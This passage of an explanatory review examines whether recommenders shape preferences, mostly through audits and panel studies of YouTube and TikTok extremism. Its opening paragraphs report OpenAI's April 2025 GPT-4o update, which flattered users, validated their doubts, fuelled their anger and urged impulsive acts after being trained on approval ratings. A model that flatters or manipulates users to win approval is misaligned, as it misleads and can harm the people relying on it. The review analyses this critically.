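A milder version of the problem reached users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so behaviour limited to 2% of them would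 still have affected 10 million people.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the ChatGPT update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because its other results were good.

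The episode shows that approval can be a misleading training signal outside a simulation, though OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings were not the only cause. It does not show that the model changed anyone's preferences, because people may already have liked flattery. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Training on longer-term feedback would help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later, but it would also reward a model for making people easier to please.

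### From an incentive to a demonstrated effect

Russell said in the World Economic Forum podcast that the evidence about social media was suggestive but "not conclusive", because the companies hold the data. He, Carroll and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The simulations support the claim that if recommendations can change people in profitable ways, some training methods will find and use those changes. They don't establish whether this has happened on a real service.

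To answer that question, researchers would first have to show that people's preferences had changed. A rise in clicks could also mean that the recommender had learned more about existing tastes, as in the sleep-reminder study, or that creators had adapted their videos to the ranking. Researchers would then have to show that the recommendations caused the change, as field experiments on political attitudes try to do. Finally, they would need evidence that the recommender favoured certain items because changing people had increased its reward in training, since even a clear effect on attitudes could be accidental.

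A company could test whether a recommender changes its users' preferences by training two recommenders on the same logs, one to predict the next response and the other to maximise viewing over several months, and assigning users to them at random. After six months, it could survey both groups about their interests and opinions, then give everyone the same feed for a week. If the long-horizon group still watched more, the difference would lie in the people or their habits, since both groups would be seeing the same videos. A matching difference in the survey answers would point to changed preferences, and the recommender's logs could show whether it had favoured the items that produced them.

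Outside researchers can rarely run such a test. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found that each method of studying this impact has a serious weakness. Simulations depend on strong assumptions, and it is hard to separate cause from coincidence in studies that only observe users. Controlled experiments are better at establishing causes, but people in the treatment group can influence those in the control group. Platforms routinely run such experiments to increase engagement, but outside researchers have only restricted access to the results.

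## Whether video recommenders offer increasingly extreme content

Outside researchers can record what a platform's recommender offers without experimenting on its users. An *audit* is a controlled study that does this with test accounts or volunteers. Many audits have tested the claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step towards *extreme content*, meaning content far from the political or factual mainstream. Researchers disagree partly because they define extreme content differently.

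### The rabbit-hole claim

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the claim that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos famous in a 2018 New York Times column. The argument is that if extreme videos hold people's attention, YouTube's use of watch time as a proxy will lead its system to recommend them. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, Tufekci reported that YouTube followed videos of Donald Trump with videos of white supremacists and Holocaust denial, and videos of Bernie Sanders with left-wing conspiracy theories. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, raised similar concerns and built AlgoTransparency, a website that tracks YouTube's recommendations.

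In 2019 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose reported on Caleb Cain, who shared his viewing history and said that YouTube had radicalised him. Roose had heard many similar stories about aimless young men who came to YouTube and fell for far-right creators. Reason (2022) quotes him as saying that some found the videos by accident while others searched for them.

One person's history can show that something happened, but not how often it happens. The term "rabbit hole" also had no precise definition, as *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) points out. To test the claim, researchers have to answer three questions:

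- How often does the recommender offer extreme videos?
- Does it offer them to everyone, or mainly to people who already watch similar ones?
- Do recommendations become more extreme as a viewer follows one after another?

A service that keeps offering flat-earth videos to someone who likes them may do harm, but this is not a rabbit hole unless the videos become more extreme than the ones the person started with.

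### Three kinds of audit

| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous crawl | A program with no viewing history opens videos and records the recommendations beside them | Covers millions of recommendations cheaply | Misses personalisation |
| Trained test accounts | Programs watch videos of a chosen kind, then follow recommendations by a fixed rule | Shows how viewing history changes what the recommender offers | The histories are artificial |
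| Volunteers with a click rule | People use their own accounts but follow a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation | Captures personalisation based on real histories | Small samples |

Auditing a recommender with a program that follows a fixed rule separates the recommender's behaviour from the viewer's. Suppose 2% of recommendations are extreme and each page shows 20. A program that clicks at random will reach an extreme video on 2% of its clicks, but a viewer looking for extreme videos will find at least one on about a third of the pages. The audit measures what the recommender offers, so it can't show how often real people click on extreme videos or whether the videos change their opinions.

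### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. The videos would stay on the site and in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to people who subscribed to the channels that posted them.

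In June 2019, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. By December, YouTube had made over 30 changes, and its post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in American watch time. That figure compares four weeks in September and October with the level in January, and it counts only viewing that came from recommendations for channels the viewer did not subscribe to. If such recommendations had produced 40 of every 100 hours people spent on borderline videos, a 70% cut would have removed 28 of the 100 hours. YouTube itself decided which videos were borderline.

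Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently checked YouTube's recommendations in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program, which had no viewing history, opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the next 20 recommendations. They then used a text classifier to estimate how likely each of the most frequently recommended videos was to promote a conspiracy theory. They had trained the classifier on videos that, for example, explained events as secret plots or contradicted the scientific consensus without evidence.

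Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of the recommendations in late 2018 and fell to a low of about 3% in June 2019, which broadly agrees with YouTube's account. But when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share fell until May 2019 and then rose again, ending only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

YouTube seems to have acted mainly against particular channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Some of that rise may be measurement error, because the classifier relied more on viewers' comments than on anything in the video. An ordinary documentary about ancient Egypt could score highly as a conspiracy video if it attracted commenters who believe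 aliens built the pyramids.

These changes make it very hard to check what Tufekci and Roose described. Outsiders can't rerun the 2016 or 2017 recommender and have no full record of what it offered. If an audit in late 2019 finds no rabbit hole, there may never have been one, or YouTube may already have removed it. Even the data from Faddoul and colleagues start only three months before the announcement and don't include personalised recommendations.

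### Viewers who moved towards the far right

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found a way to look further back, using comments. They collected 330,925 videos and 72 million comments from 349 channels, which they sorted into four groups:

- 68 media channels, such as Vox and the Guardian
- 85 channels in the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ
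- 112 "alt-lite" channels, whose creators deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas
- 84 "alt-right" channels, whose creators support fringe ideas such as a state for white people only

The researchers counted only alt-right channels as extreme. They followed people who in 2017 had commented on alt-lite or intellectual dark web videos but not on alt-right ones. By 2018, about 12% of those they could still track, more than 60,000 people, had commented on at least one alt-right video. For people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was about 5%. Roughly 40% of those commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on alt-lite or intellectual dark web videos.

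Commenters are a small and unusual part of the audience. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, note that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only about 10,000 comments. They also object that people may comment on a video to attack it. Such comments were probably rare, since Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticised the video.

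The comments are good evidence that some people moved towards the far right, but they don't show what moved them. Creators in these groups often appeared on one another's shows. For example, Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A viewer could follow the guests from one show to the next without using recommendations.

To examine the recommender itself, the researchers crawled its recommendations anonymously between May and July 2019. Only 0.13% of the video recommendations from alt-lite channels led to alt-right ones. The figure was 0.03% for intellectual dark web channels and zero for media channels. YouTube also suggested related channels at the time, and these suggestions made the alt-right easier to reach. In a simulation, a viewer who started at an alt-lite channel and followed up to five channel suggestions had about a 4%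 chance of coming across an alt-right channel. A viewer who started at an intellectual dark web channel had a 1.5% chance of coming across an alt-right channel and a 25% chance of coming across an alt-lite one.

The comments cover the years up to 2018, but the crawl took place after YouTube's change, so the crawl's low figures can't rule out that the recommender played a larger role earlier. The lead author, Ribeiro (2019), wrote that the paper does not clear the recommender of responsibility. According to Tubefilter (2020), he agreed at a conference the next year that it is very hard to blame YouTube or its recommender for the radicalisation.

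### A crawl that pointed towards the mainstream

Ledwich and Zaitsev reached a much bolder conclusion in December 2019. They classified 816 political channels and collected the recommendations that YouTube showed to an anonymous visitor. To estimate how many times viewers of one channel had seen a recommendation for another, they multiplied the first channel's views by the share of its recommendations that led to the second.

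YouTube's recommendations favoured large mainstream outlets over independent creators on both left and right. The channels closest to the usual idea of extremism, which the researchers labelled "white identitarian" and "conspiracy", received almost no recommendations. Viewers of conspiracy channels saw an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels, a category that included Fox News, than viewers of those channels saw for conspiracy channels. The researchers tested four versions of the radicalisation claim, rejected three, and found partial support for the fourth, that YouTube gives viewers of radical content more of the same.

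Critics objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had studied recommendations made to anonymous visitors. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reports that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that this design could not test a theory about personalised recommendations. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, considered the data valuable but rewrote the paper's abstract so that its conclusions covered only new users without a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had written that they did not expect personalised recommendations to be drastically different, but had not tested this.

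According to Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich replied that much of the research supporting the radicalisation theory also collected recommendations anonymously. This is a fair point about consistency, and it applies to the crawl by Ribeiro and colleagues. But it doesn't answer the objection, since people who already watch political videos are the most likely to get extreme recommendations.

### Accounts with a viewing history

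Later audits used test accounts with a viewing history. Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper (2022), in *Radical bubbles on YouTube?*, repeated the earlier study with programs given individual preferences. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes a similar test on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, in which only YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had viewed far-right material.

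The largest such audit is *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023). They created 100,000 test accounts and assigned each to one of five political positions, from very left to very right. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from its position. It then opened a randomly chosen political video and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The accounts were not logged in to Google, but YouTube could still use cookies to personalise recommendations based on their viewing history, which the earlier crawls lacked.

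To place a video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R prominent right-wing accounts and L left-wing ones, the video's slant was

(R − L)/(R + L),

which runs from −1 to +1. Videos at +0.6 or above counted as very right.

The home page mostly recommended videos that matched the accounts' existing slant. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. The videos hardly became more extreme along the chain of recommendations, however. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of the very-left videos that very-left accounts watched went from −0.75 to −0.79. The share of very-right videos did grow for very-right accounts, to 1.7 times its starting level after one step, but it was only about 1.4 times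 that level after 20.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations for 4,150 channels that they called problematic. Their share of all recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. At least one was encountered by 36.1% of accounts, including 40% of the very-right accounts and 32% of the centrist ones. The accounts encountered only about 90,000 such recommendations in total, an average of less than one each.

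The list of problematic channels was also broad. It included QAnon and white supremacist channels, but also socialist, religious conservative and intellectual dark web channels, so a recommendation for Joe Rogan could count. The increase shows that YouTube offered more channels from outside the political mainstream as the chain went on, but it doesn't show how many of them most people would call extreme.

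*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, used stronger wording, reporting that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". In that version, the average slant moved from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left. The published paper reports smaller changes and describes them as not meaningful in practice.

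The accounts also followed every recommendation. Ribeiro told Tech Policy Press that real people don't do this, and that the accounts' histories were not those of real users (*New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*).

To avoid the problem of artificial watch histories, Megan Brown and colleagues at New York University recruited 527 volunteers to use their own YouTube accounts in autumn 2020. Each volunteer began with an assigned video and followed 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always clicking the third one. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022) reports that the recommendations drifted slightly to the right for people of all political views and became somewhat narrower politically. Very few volunteers ended up in anything like an extremist rabbit hole.

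### Why the audits seem to disagree

The findings conflict much less when the three questions are considered separately. The audits generally found that YouTube offered some extreme or fringe content, and that people who had watched partisan videos got more of the same. None found a strong tendency for recommendations to become steadily more extreme. Faddoul and colleagues, among YouTube's sharper critics, accept that after the change it no longer recommended videos more conspiratorial than the one a person had just watched.

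Researchers then describe similar facts in different terms. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways" to such content, which would be true if there were only one such pathway and hardly anyone took it. Ledwich and Zaitsev asked where most of the traffic goes. Both conclusions can be correct, because a recommender can send most viewers to CNN and a few to white supremacists.

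Different definitions of "extreme" explain much of the remaining disagreement between studies. The 2022 version of the Haroon study cites Ledwich and Zaitsev as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones, but Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube steers people away from extremism. White identitarian and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations in their data, so the 16% must depend on a much wider definition of "extreme".

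### TikTok and other short-video feeds

TikTok shows one video after another, so the user doesn't choose from a list. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested its recommendations with 68 accounts and five topics: US politics, vaccination, climate change, the flat-earth theory and, as a neutral comparison, cooking. A language model used each video's description and transcript to judge whether the video matched the account's interests. If it did, the account played the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped the video after a second or two.

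In the main test, 32 accounts each watched 25 videos that took one side of a controversial topic. They then used TikTok's main feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days in September 2025. There were eight accounts for each topic, and together they received the following:

| Topic the accounts had watched | Videos on that topic in their feeds |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
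| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon filled 60% to 80% of the feed for the accounts interested in politics, and their share stayed in that range. For accounts interested in the other three topics, cooking videos eventually took over the feed, which Pecher and colleagues call a neutralising effect.

The audit's design probably caused part of the effect. The accounts also liked every cooking video they saw, so TikTok had good reason to show them more cooking. But the political accounts did the same, and cooking never displaced politics in their feeds. Popularity doesn't explain the whole difference either, since the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics were both widely used. TikTok may have been limiting topics prone to misinformation, though an outside audit can't confirm this.

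The political accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with, and that balance did not shift over time. This is strong reinforcement, but it isn't evidence that the recommendations became more extreme. The researchers recorded whether a video leaned left or right, not how extreme it was, so a mild campaign message and a call for violence from the same side would have counted the same.

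In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that watched and liked political videos from both sides. Roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos these accounts received leaned left. Earlier audits had found the opposite. In their review, Pecher and colleagues describe one from the 2024 presidential election in which TikTok favoured right-leaning videos even for accounts that had started with left-leaning videos. Most of that skew came from videos attacking the other party.

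The two results need not conflict. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events during their audit may have affected the mix. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so a recommender that favoured attacks on whoever was in power would have leaned right in the first audit and left in the second. No one has tested this explanation, and four accounts are too few to establish a general lean in either direction.

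Short-video feeds can also lead people away from politics. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, followed chains of ten recommendations from 500 videos about territorial disputes in the South China Sea and 500 on general subjects. The recommendations differed more from the starting videos when those were about the disputes. But the method measures only how much the images and their captions differ, so it would score a move to cat videos and a move to war propaganda similarly.

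Campaign groups also publish audits, often using very few accounts; a June 2026 report on Instagram used two. A test of that size can prove that Instagram recommended a particular video to a particular account, which may be enough to show that a safety rule failed. It can't show how often this happens. If the two accounts received different videos, the cause could be their viewing histories or the ordinary variation between any two feeds. To separate these causes, researchers need to measure how much feeds differ among several accounts with identical histories.

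## Who watches extreme videos and how they reach them

Audits show what a recommender offers, but they don't show how many people watch extreme videos or how people find them. To study real viewing, researchers use a *browsing panel*, a group of people who let software record the web pages they visit. Panels show what each person watched and which page they came from, but most don't show the recommendations the person saw and ignored.

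### Four years of American viewing

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a panel of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on desktop computers between January 2016 and December 2019. Most of this period came before YouTube's January 2019 change, so the data cover the years that Tufekci and Roose wrote about.

The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six groups, using labels from earlier audits. Their far-right group included alt-right channels and others that promoted white supremacy. A separate "anti-woke" group consisted mostly of intellectual dark web channels and others that define themselves by opposing progressive movements.

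People whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users in a given month, and their number fell slightly after late 2016. But far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, so a small audience was watching more. The share for anti-woke videos grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02%. Although these percentages are small, the researchers estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month.

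To see how people reached these videos, the researchers looked at the page each person visited just before. The table shows the percentage of views that followed each kind of page.

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Anti-woke videos | Left-wing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| YouTube home page | 7.9 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Search | 6.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| A channel's page | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
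| A website outside YouTube | 41.3 | 35.5 | 33.7 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise that most far-right views did not follow another video, but YouTube's home page also consists largely of recommendations. When views from the home page are added to the first row, a recommendation could have prompted about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% of left-wing views. The true figure could be higher, because the method can miss videos that YouTube played automatically in a background tab. Recommendations may therefore have led to a large share of far-right viewing, but there is no sign that they mattered more for far-right videos than for others.

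In viewing sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations gradually led people to more extreme videos, the share of far-right videos should also have risen as the session went on. This test is limited because 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, and a person could change over months without changing much in one evening.

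The researchers also found that, from one month to the next, about 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience, while 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, although the data can't show whether their interest in such material began on YouTube or elsewhere.

### A few heavy viewers

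*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, a later study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, recorded what YouTube recommended to people as well as what they watched. The researchers recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened, including the list of suggested videos and whether they subscribed to the channel.

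The researchers classed 322 channels as "alternative" and 290 as "extremist". The alternative channels, which include Joe Rogan's and Candace Owens's, present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The extremist channels come from lists of white supremacist, alt-right and hateful channels compiled by academics, journalists and campaign groups. One belonged to David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

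During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video. Among people who saw any video of either kind, the median viewing time was 1.1 minutes a week for alternative videos and 0.6 minutes for extremist ones. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative videos, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. In a sample of this size, 0.6% is about seven people, so the study's estimates of extremist viewing time depend heavily on them.

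People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos and 85% of views of extremist videos. About half of the views of both kinds came from outside YouTube, compared with 42% for mainstream news. Sites with little moderation, such as Gab and 4chan, led to 9.3% of views of extremist videos, even though few people use those sites.

Viewers also tended to have held hostile attitudes for some time. Most participants had answered questions in 2018 about sexism and race, such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The researchers estimated that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week in 2020, compared with 383 minutes for someone with the highest score.

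The recommendations resembled those in the audits. When people watched an alternative video, 48% of the suggestions beside it were other alternative videos. Suggestions for alternative videos were very rare beside mainstream news and non-political videos, which made up about 97% of viewing.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Participants | Video visits |
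|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The video's channel was in a more extreme category than the previous one | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 3.0% | 0.01% |

For 1.0% of participants, at least one event meeting all four conditions ended at an extremist video. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because they recorded the typical participant for only 133 days and missed viewing on phones and in other browsers.

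The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had already subscribed. This makes sense if a subscription shows what a person wants independently of YouTube, but *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that recommendations may have introduced some subscribers to the channels. The 2018 survey can't rule out YouTube's influence either, because people could have absorbed hostile attitudes from recommended videos before they answered it.

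### Why audits and panels can both be right

Audits found that YouTube recommends some extreme videos to accounts that choose videos by a fixed rule, but panel studies found that few people reach such videos through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a simulation in which both findings hold.

It has 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's and suggests 20 videos that those ten watched.

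When simulated users clicked at random, the recommender offered them more and more videos from both extremes. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead chose according to their tastes, those who started in the centre rarely saw or picked extreme videos.

The researchers compared these choices with what users would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. If a user would have chosen far-right videos 10% of the time, the recommender amplifies those videos only if they make up more than 10% of what that user watches. By this measure, the recommender reduced viewing of extreme videos on average.

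The result depends on how few people like a topic, not on its politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. They call the model an "existence proof" and did not test many settings. The model also gives every user fixed tastes, so it shows how audits and panels could disagree when nobody's tastes change, but it can't show whether recommendations change them.

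### Four accounts with the same history

Neither a panel nor an audit shows what the same person would have watched by following recommendations alone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approached this question by making copies of real viewers:

1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched between October 2021 and December 2022, from a new desktop panel.
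2. Four logged-in accounts each watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One account, the control, continued with the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the first suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the home page.

The researchers gave each video a score based on its channel's politics, where zero is neutral and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. They then calculated

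preference = average score of the control's videos − average score of the recommendation-follower's videos.

Suppose the control's videos average 0.20 and those of an account following recommendations average 0.08. Because both accounts had identical histories, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.12 to the person's own preference for partisan videos. If YouTube had been pushing this viewer further right, the second average would be higher and the difference negative.

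The experiment ran in early 2023 with 125 viewing histories, called focal users. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people with low, medium or high far-right viewing. For centrist users, the four accounts watched similarly neutral videos. For far-right users, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. With either sidebar rule, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores.

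The researchers found a similar pattern among far-left viewers. They also subscribed the accounts of the heaviest far-right viewers to each person's three favourite channels, but this made little difference.

In a second experiment, accounts copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar's suggestions looked like those for someone who had always watched centrist videos. The change took no longer for accounts that had copied a far-right viewer for 120 videos. The home page changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

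### What the subtraction leaves out

The method separates the recommender's current suggestions from a person's existing preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. Someone whom YouTube introduced to far-right channels in 2017 could have been looking for them unprompted by 2022, and the method would attribute all of that interest to the person. The researchers also limit their findings to the years after YouTube's 2019 change.

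Some of the control's 60 videos may also have come from recommendations that the real person clicked on. The experiment therefore compares a person who uses YouTube normally with an account that lets YouTube choose everything. It doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations.

This matters because people choose selectively. If most suggestions in a sidebar are mainstream, an account that clicks at random will make the recommender appear to moderate viewing, even though a far-right enthusiast could pick the few far-right suggestions without ever searching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues provide good evidence that recommendations alone did not make viewing more partisan on average, but their design can't rule out that recommendations made extreme videos easier to find for people who wanted them.

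### People whose views became more extreme

Panels and test accounts record viewing but not beliefs. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) combined a year of viewing data with two surveys of 1,100 American adults, in August 2021 and August 2022. Each person answered questions on two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. The questions used a seven-point scale to measure each person's support for breaking the law or using violence on behalf of their own side.

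The researchers took the larger of each person's two changes. They labelled 158 people "more extreme" because this change was more than one standard deviation above the average, and 855 "unchanged" because theirs was within one standard deviation of it. The analysis covers the 52 people in the first group and the 286 in the second who had watched at least 50 YouTube videos.

A program counted words associated with anger, grievance and similar themes in the videos' titles and transcripts. Videos watched by the group that became more extreme contained 6.8% more anger words and 13% more grievance words. However, the share of anger words in that group's viewing fell by roughly 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the unchanged group. It should probably have risen in the first group if angry videos were making people steadily more extreme, or if people sought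 out angrier videos as their views hardened.

The sample can't support firm conclusions about who becomes extreme. Survey answers vary from one year to the next even when beliefs don't, so choosing the people with the largest measured changes also selects those whose answers happened to vary most. This is the same regressional error that makes the best of many noisy options look better than it is. The statistical tests also make the differences look more certain than they are, because the researchers drew videos at random thousands of times and treated the draws as separate observations. Even a difference of 0.2% counted as significant, although only 52 people became more extreme.

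### Do producers lead their audiences?

Chandio and Nithyanand also examined the channels. They identified 34 that viewers in the more extreme group watched unusually often and compared them with 203 that the group watched less than expected. Videos from the first set contained 39.8% more anger. But 70% of the channels in the first set covered news and politics, compared with 34% in the second. The first set included CNN, MSNBC and Fox as well as Ben Shapiro's show. Some of the extra anger may therefore come from comparing news with entertainment.

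The researchers used a *Granger test* to find out whether producers or viewers moved first. It checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of a second series compared with using the second series' past alone. For example, if anger in new videos rises on Monday and anger in the videos people watch rises on Thursday, production helps to predict viewing.

In the more extreme group, production of videos with anger, language about power or references to opposing groups predicted viewing of such videos. The reverse held only for anger, which suggests a feedback loop in which angry videos attract viewers and producers respond by making more of them.

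A Granger test can't establish causes, as the researchers acknowledge. News events are an obvious alternative explanation. When Russia invaded Ukraine, channels could have covered it at once and people could have watched over the following days, without either influencing the other. The 52 viewers also could not plausibly have changed what CNN produced, so the result makes sense only if they stand in for a much larger audience. The researchers ran 24 tests and found six significant results. Chance alone would produce about one, and probably more, because they reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each test.

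### Supply and demand

The political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that an audience for far-right videos may have existed before the videos did. Their explanation doesn't depend on recommendations changing anyone's mind. In an early version of the paper, which Ribeiro discussed in 2019, they mocked the usual story as the "zombie bite" theory, in which a far-right video infects an otherwise moderate viewer.

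On the supply side, YouTube made political video cheap to produce. One person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour and earn a living from donations. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from one donation site before leaving it. On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to people with grievances, few social ties and a lot of free time, who may find a sense of community around a creator. Television offered these viewers little that matched their views, so when YouTube offered more, they could switch to it without changing their opinions.

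Munger and Phillips support this account with view counts for 35 right-wing channels. Views of alt-right and alt-lite videos rose until 2016 and fell steeply from mid-2017, although those channels were uploading more. Views of mainstream conservative channels held steady or grew. Recent videos had less time to collect views before the researchers counted them, but this was also true of the conservative channels. The decline began well before YouTube announced its change in January 2019, so that change can't have started it.

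The decline fits the idea that some viewers had settled for far-right videos until more mainstream conservatives arrived. But Munger and Phillips concede that YouTube may have made earlier, unannounced changes. They also accept that far-right videos may radicalise some of their keenest viewers. In panel data from the same years, far-right viewing time grew but the number of regular viewers did not, which suggests a more committed audience.

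Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, argues that creators watch their views, likes and comments and adapt their videos to what audiences reward, so that audiences and creators radicalise one another. On this account, creators use engagement as a proxy, as the recommender does. A creator who notices that angry videos do better will make more of them, even if YouTube recommends every video fairly. An audit that measures only how the recommender treats existing videos would miss this effect.

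The two accounts also suggest different remedies. In a project summary for the Social Science Research Council's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger reasoned that if committed ideologues make most extremist videos, YouTube would have to demote or ban them. If people make the videos for money, removing the income could be enough.

### How large an effect these studies could miss

The panels and the bot experiments mostly report averages, and an average can stay flat while a few people change a great deal. Even if no one in a sample of n people is affected, the true rate r could be as high as the value that satisfies

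(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05,

because a sample with no cases would still turn up 5% of the time at that rate. The bot experiment included 32 centrist histories. Even if YouTube had pushed none of those viewers towards extreme videos, the true rate among similar viewers could be as high as 9%. For the 17 histories with the heaviest far-right viewing, the limit is 16%.

The panels are larger, but the behaviour they are meant to detect is rarer. In 2020, 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist video without subscribing to any such channel. YouTube has roughly 250 million American users, so the same rate would amount to 2.5 million people. Most would probably watch one video and leave. If one in 100 became a committed follower, that would be 25,000 people, or one user in 10,000.

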